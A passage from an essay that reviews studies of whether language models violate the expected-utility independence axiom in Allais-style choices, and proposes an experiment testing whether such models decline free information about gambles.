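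That figure is hard to interpret because language models can answer the same question differently each time. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) explains that the usual test is biased against expected utility when choices are partly random. For example, suppose a noisy expected-utility maximiser picks a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 in 80% of trials. Mixing each option with a 3/4 chance of nothing cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter. Under the standard logistic model of random choice, the agent now picks the 25% chance of 3,000 only 59% of the time. If the two choices are independent, the Allais pattern appears in 0.80 × 0.41 ≈ 33% of pairs and its opposite in 0.20 × 0.59 ≈ 12%. The agent therefore appears to violate independence 45% of the time, although its underlying preferences satisfy the axiom. A change in the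 majority choice is better evidence of a real violation, and it doesn't happen here.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, ran the most systematic test, covering all four axioms. For independence, they compared a model's choice between two lotteries with its choice after mixing both with the same third lottery. In their example, one option has a 67% chance of paying $30 and the other has a 67% chance of paying $20. Both pay $10 otherwise. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that didn't.

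This is good evidence that reasoning makes models more consistent, but it reveals little about Allais-type preferences. The test prompts told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so a wrong answer is a failure to follow an instruction. The example is also too easy, because $30 is better than $20 whatever weights an agent gives to probabilities, so the agent at the wheel would pass.

Other studies suggest that newer models are closer to maximising expected value. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred utilities from models' choices and found that the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes in larger models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that reasoning models came close to maximising expected payoffs, while conversational models behaved more like people. However, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that in an older generation, which included GPT-4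 and Claude 3 Opus, the more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences.

In the most recent study, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a sure amount, and found the amount at which each model was indifferent. It was about 7.6 for GPT-4.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6, which they count as risk-neutral on their scale. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, being more averse to risk and more sensitive to how they presented the choice. But every gamble had even odds, so the experiment can't detect a violation of independence. An expected-utility maximiser that cares less about each extra token would also accept fewer than 10 sure tokens in place of the gamble.

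### An experiment that would join the two

None of these tests of independence offered the model information. A test of Wakker's claim would have to measure a violation and then offer the same model free partial information about the same gambles. Such a test could restate the wheel in SAFE's terms. A project has a 1/4 chance of passing an outside review and earns nothing if it fails. The model must choose between a cautious version, which earns 3,000 points if the project passes, and an ambitious version, which has an 80% chance of earning 4,000 if it passes. The model can choose now or read the review's verdict first. Reading the verdict is free, doesn't affect the review, and leaves both versions available.

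The first step is to ask the model, in many separate sessions, to choose between the sure 3,000 and the 80% gamble with no review, and then to choose a version before the review. The model violates independence in the right way if it usually picks the sure 3,000 in the first case and the ambitious version in the second. It should then get the chance to read the verdict, with a bonus of 50 points on any winnings if it does. Without the bonus, an expected-utility maximiser might refuse the verdict at random, because the verdict has no value to it. With the decision weights used earlier, the agent at the wheel would still refuse, since it values a 25% chance of 3,050 at about 887 and its preferred gamble at 1,043.

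| Type of agent | Choice with no review | Choice before the review | Reads the verdict for a bonus? | Choice after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected points | Gamble | Ambitious | Yes | Ambitious |
| Naive violator | Sure 3,000 | Ambitious | Yes | Cautious |
| Sophisticated violator | Sure 3,000 | Ambitious | No | Cautious, if made to read it |
| Resolute agent or Machina's agent | Sure 3,000 | Ambitious | Yes | Ambitious |

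Two controls would help rule out other explanations. First, the experimenter could offer to tell the model both the verdict and whether the ambitious version would succeed. The agent at the wheel would accept this offer, so a model that refused it too would probably have some other reason for avoiding information. Second, the experimenter could lower the sure amount to 2,000. The agent at the wheel would then pick the ambitious version with or without the verdict, so it would take the bonus.

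All the questions should ask for choices, not prices. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports 25,920 calls to four models, including GPT-5.5. The models' choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. An experiment that measured violations of independence with prices and refusals of free evidence with choices could mistake this inconsistency for Wakker's effect. The amounts should also differ from 3,000 and 4,000, because models have probably read about the original problem.

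Whether a choice violates independence also depends on how its outcomes are described. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that Allais-type choices can satisfy independence if an outcome includes what the agent would have received from the other option. So the prompt could say that nobody will ever find out how the other version would have done.

A similar test would work for threshold goals. The experimenter could give a model a target of 9 and Sally's prizes, and first check whether it ever takes 9 when 10 is available. If it always takes 10, the news can't make it worse off.

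The hardest part may be finding a suitable model. A model that maximises expected points picks the gamble in every case, so it never violates the independence axiom. Older models, or newer ones with reasoning switched off, are more likely to violate it, but they may be worse at predicting their own later choices. In that case they would read the verdict, as the naive violator does.
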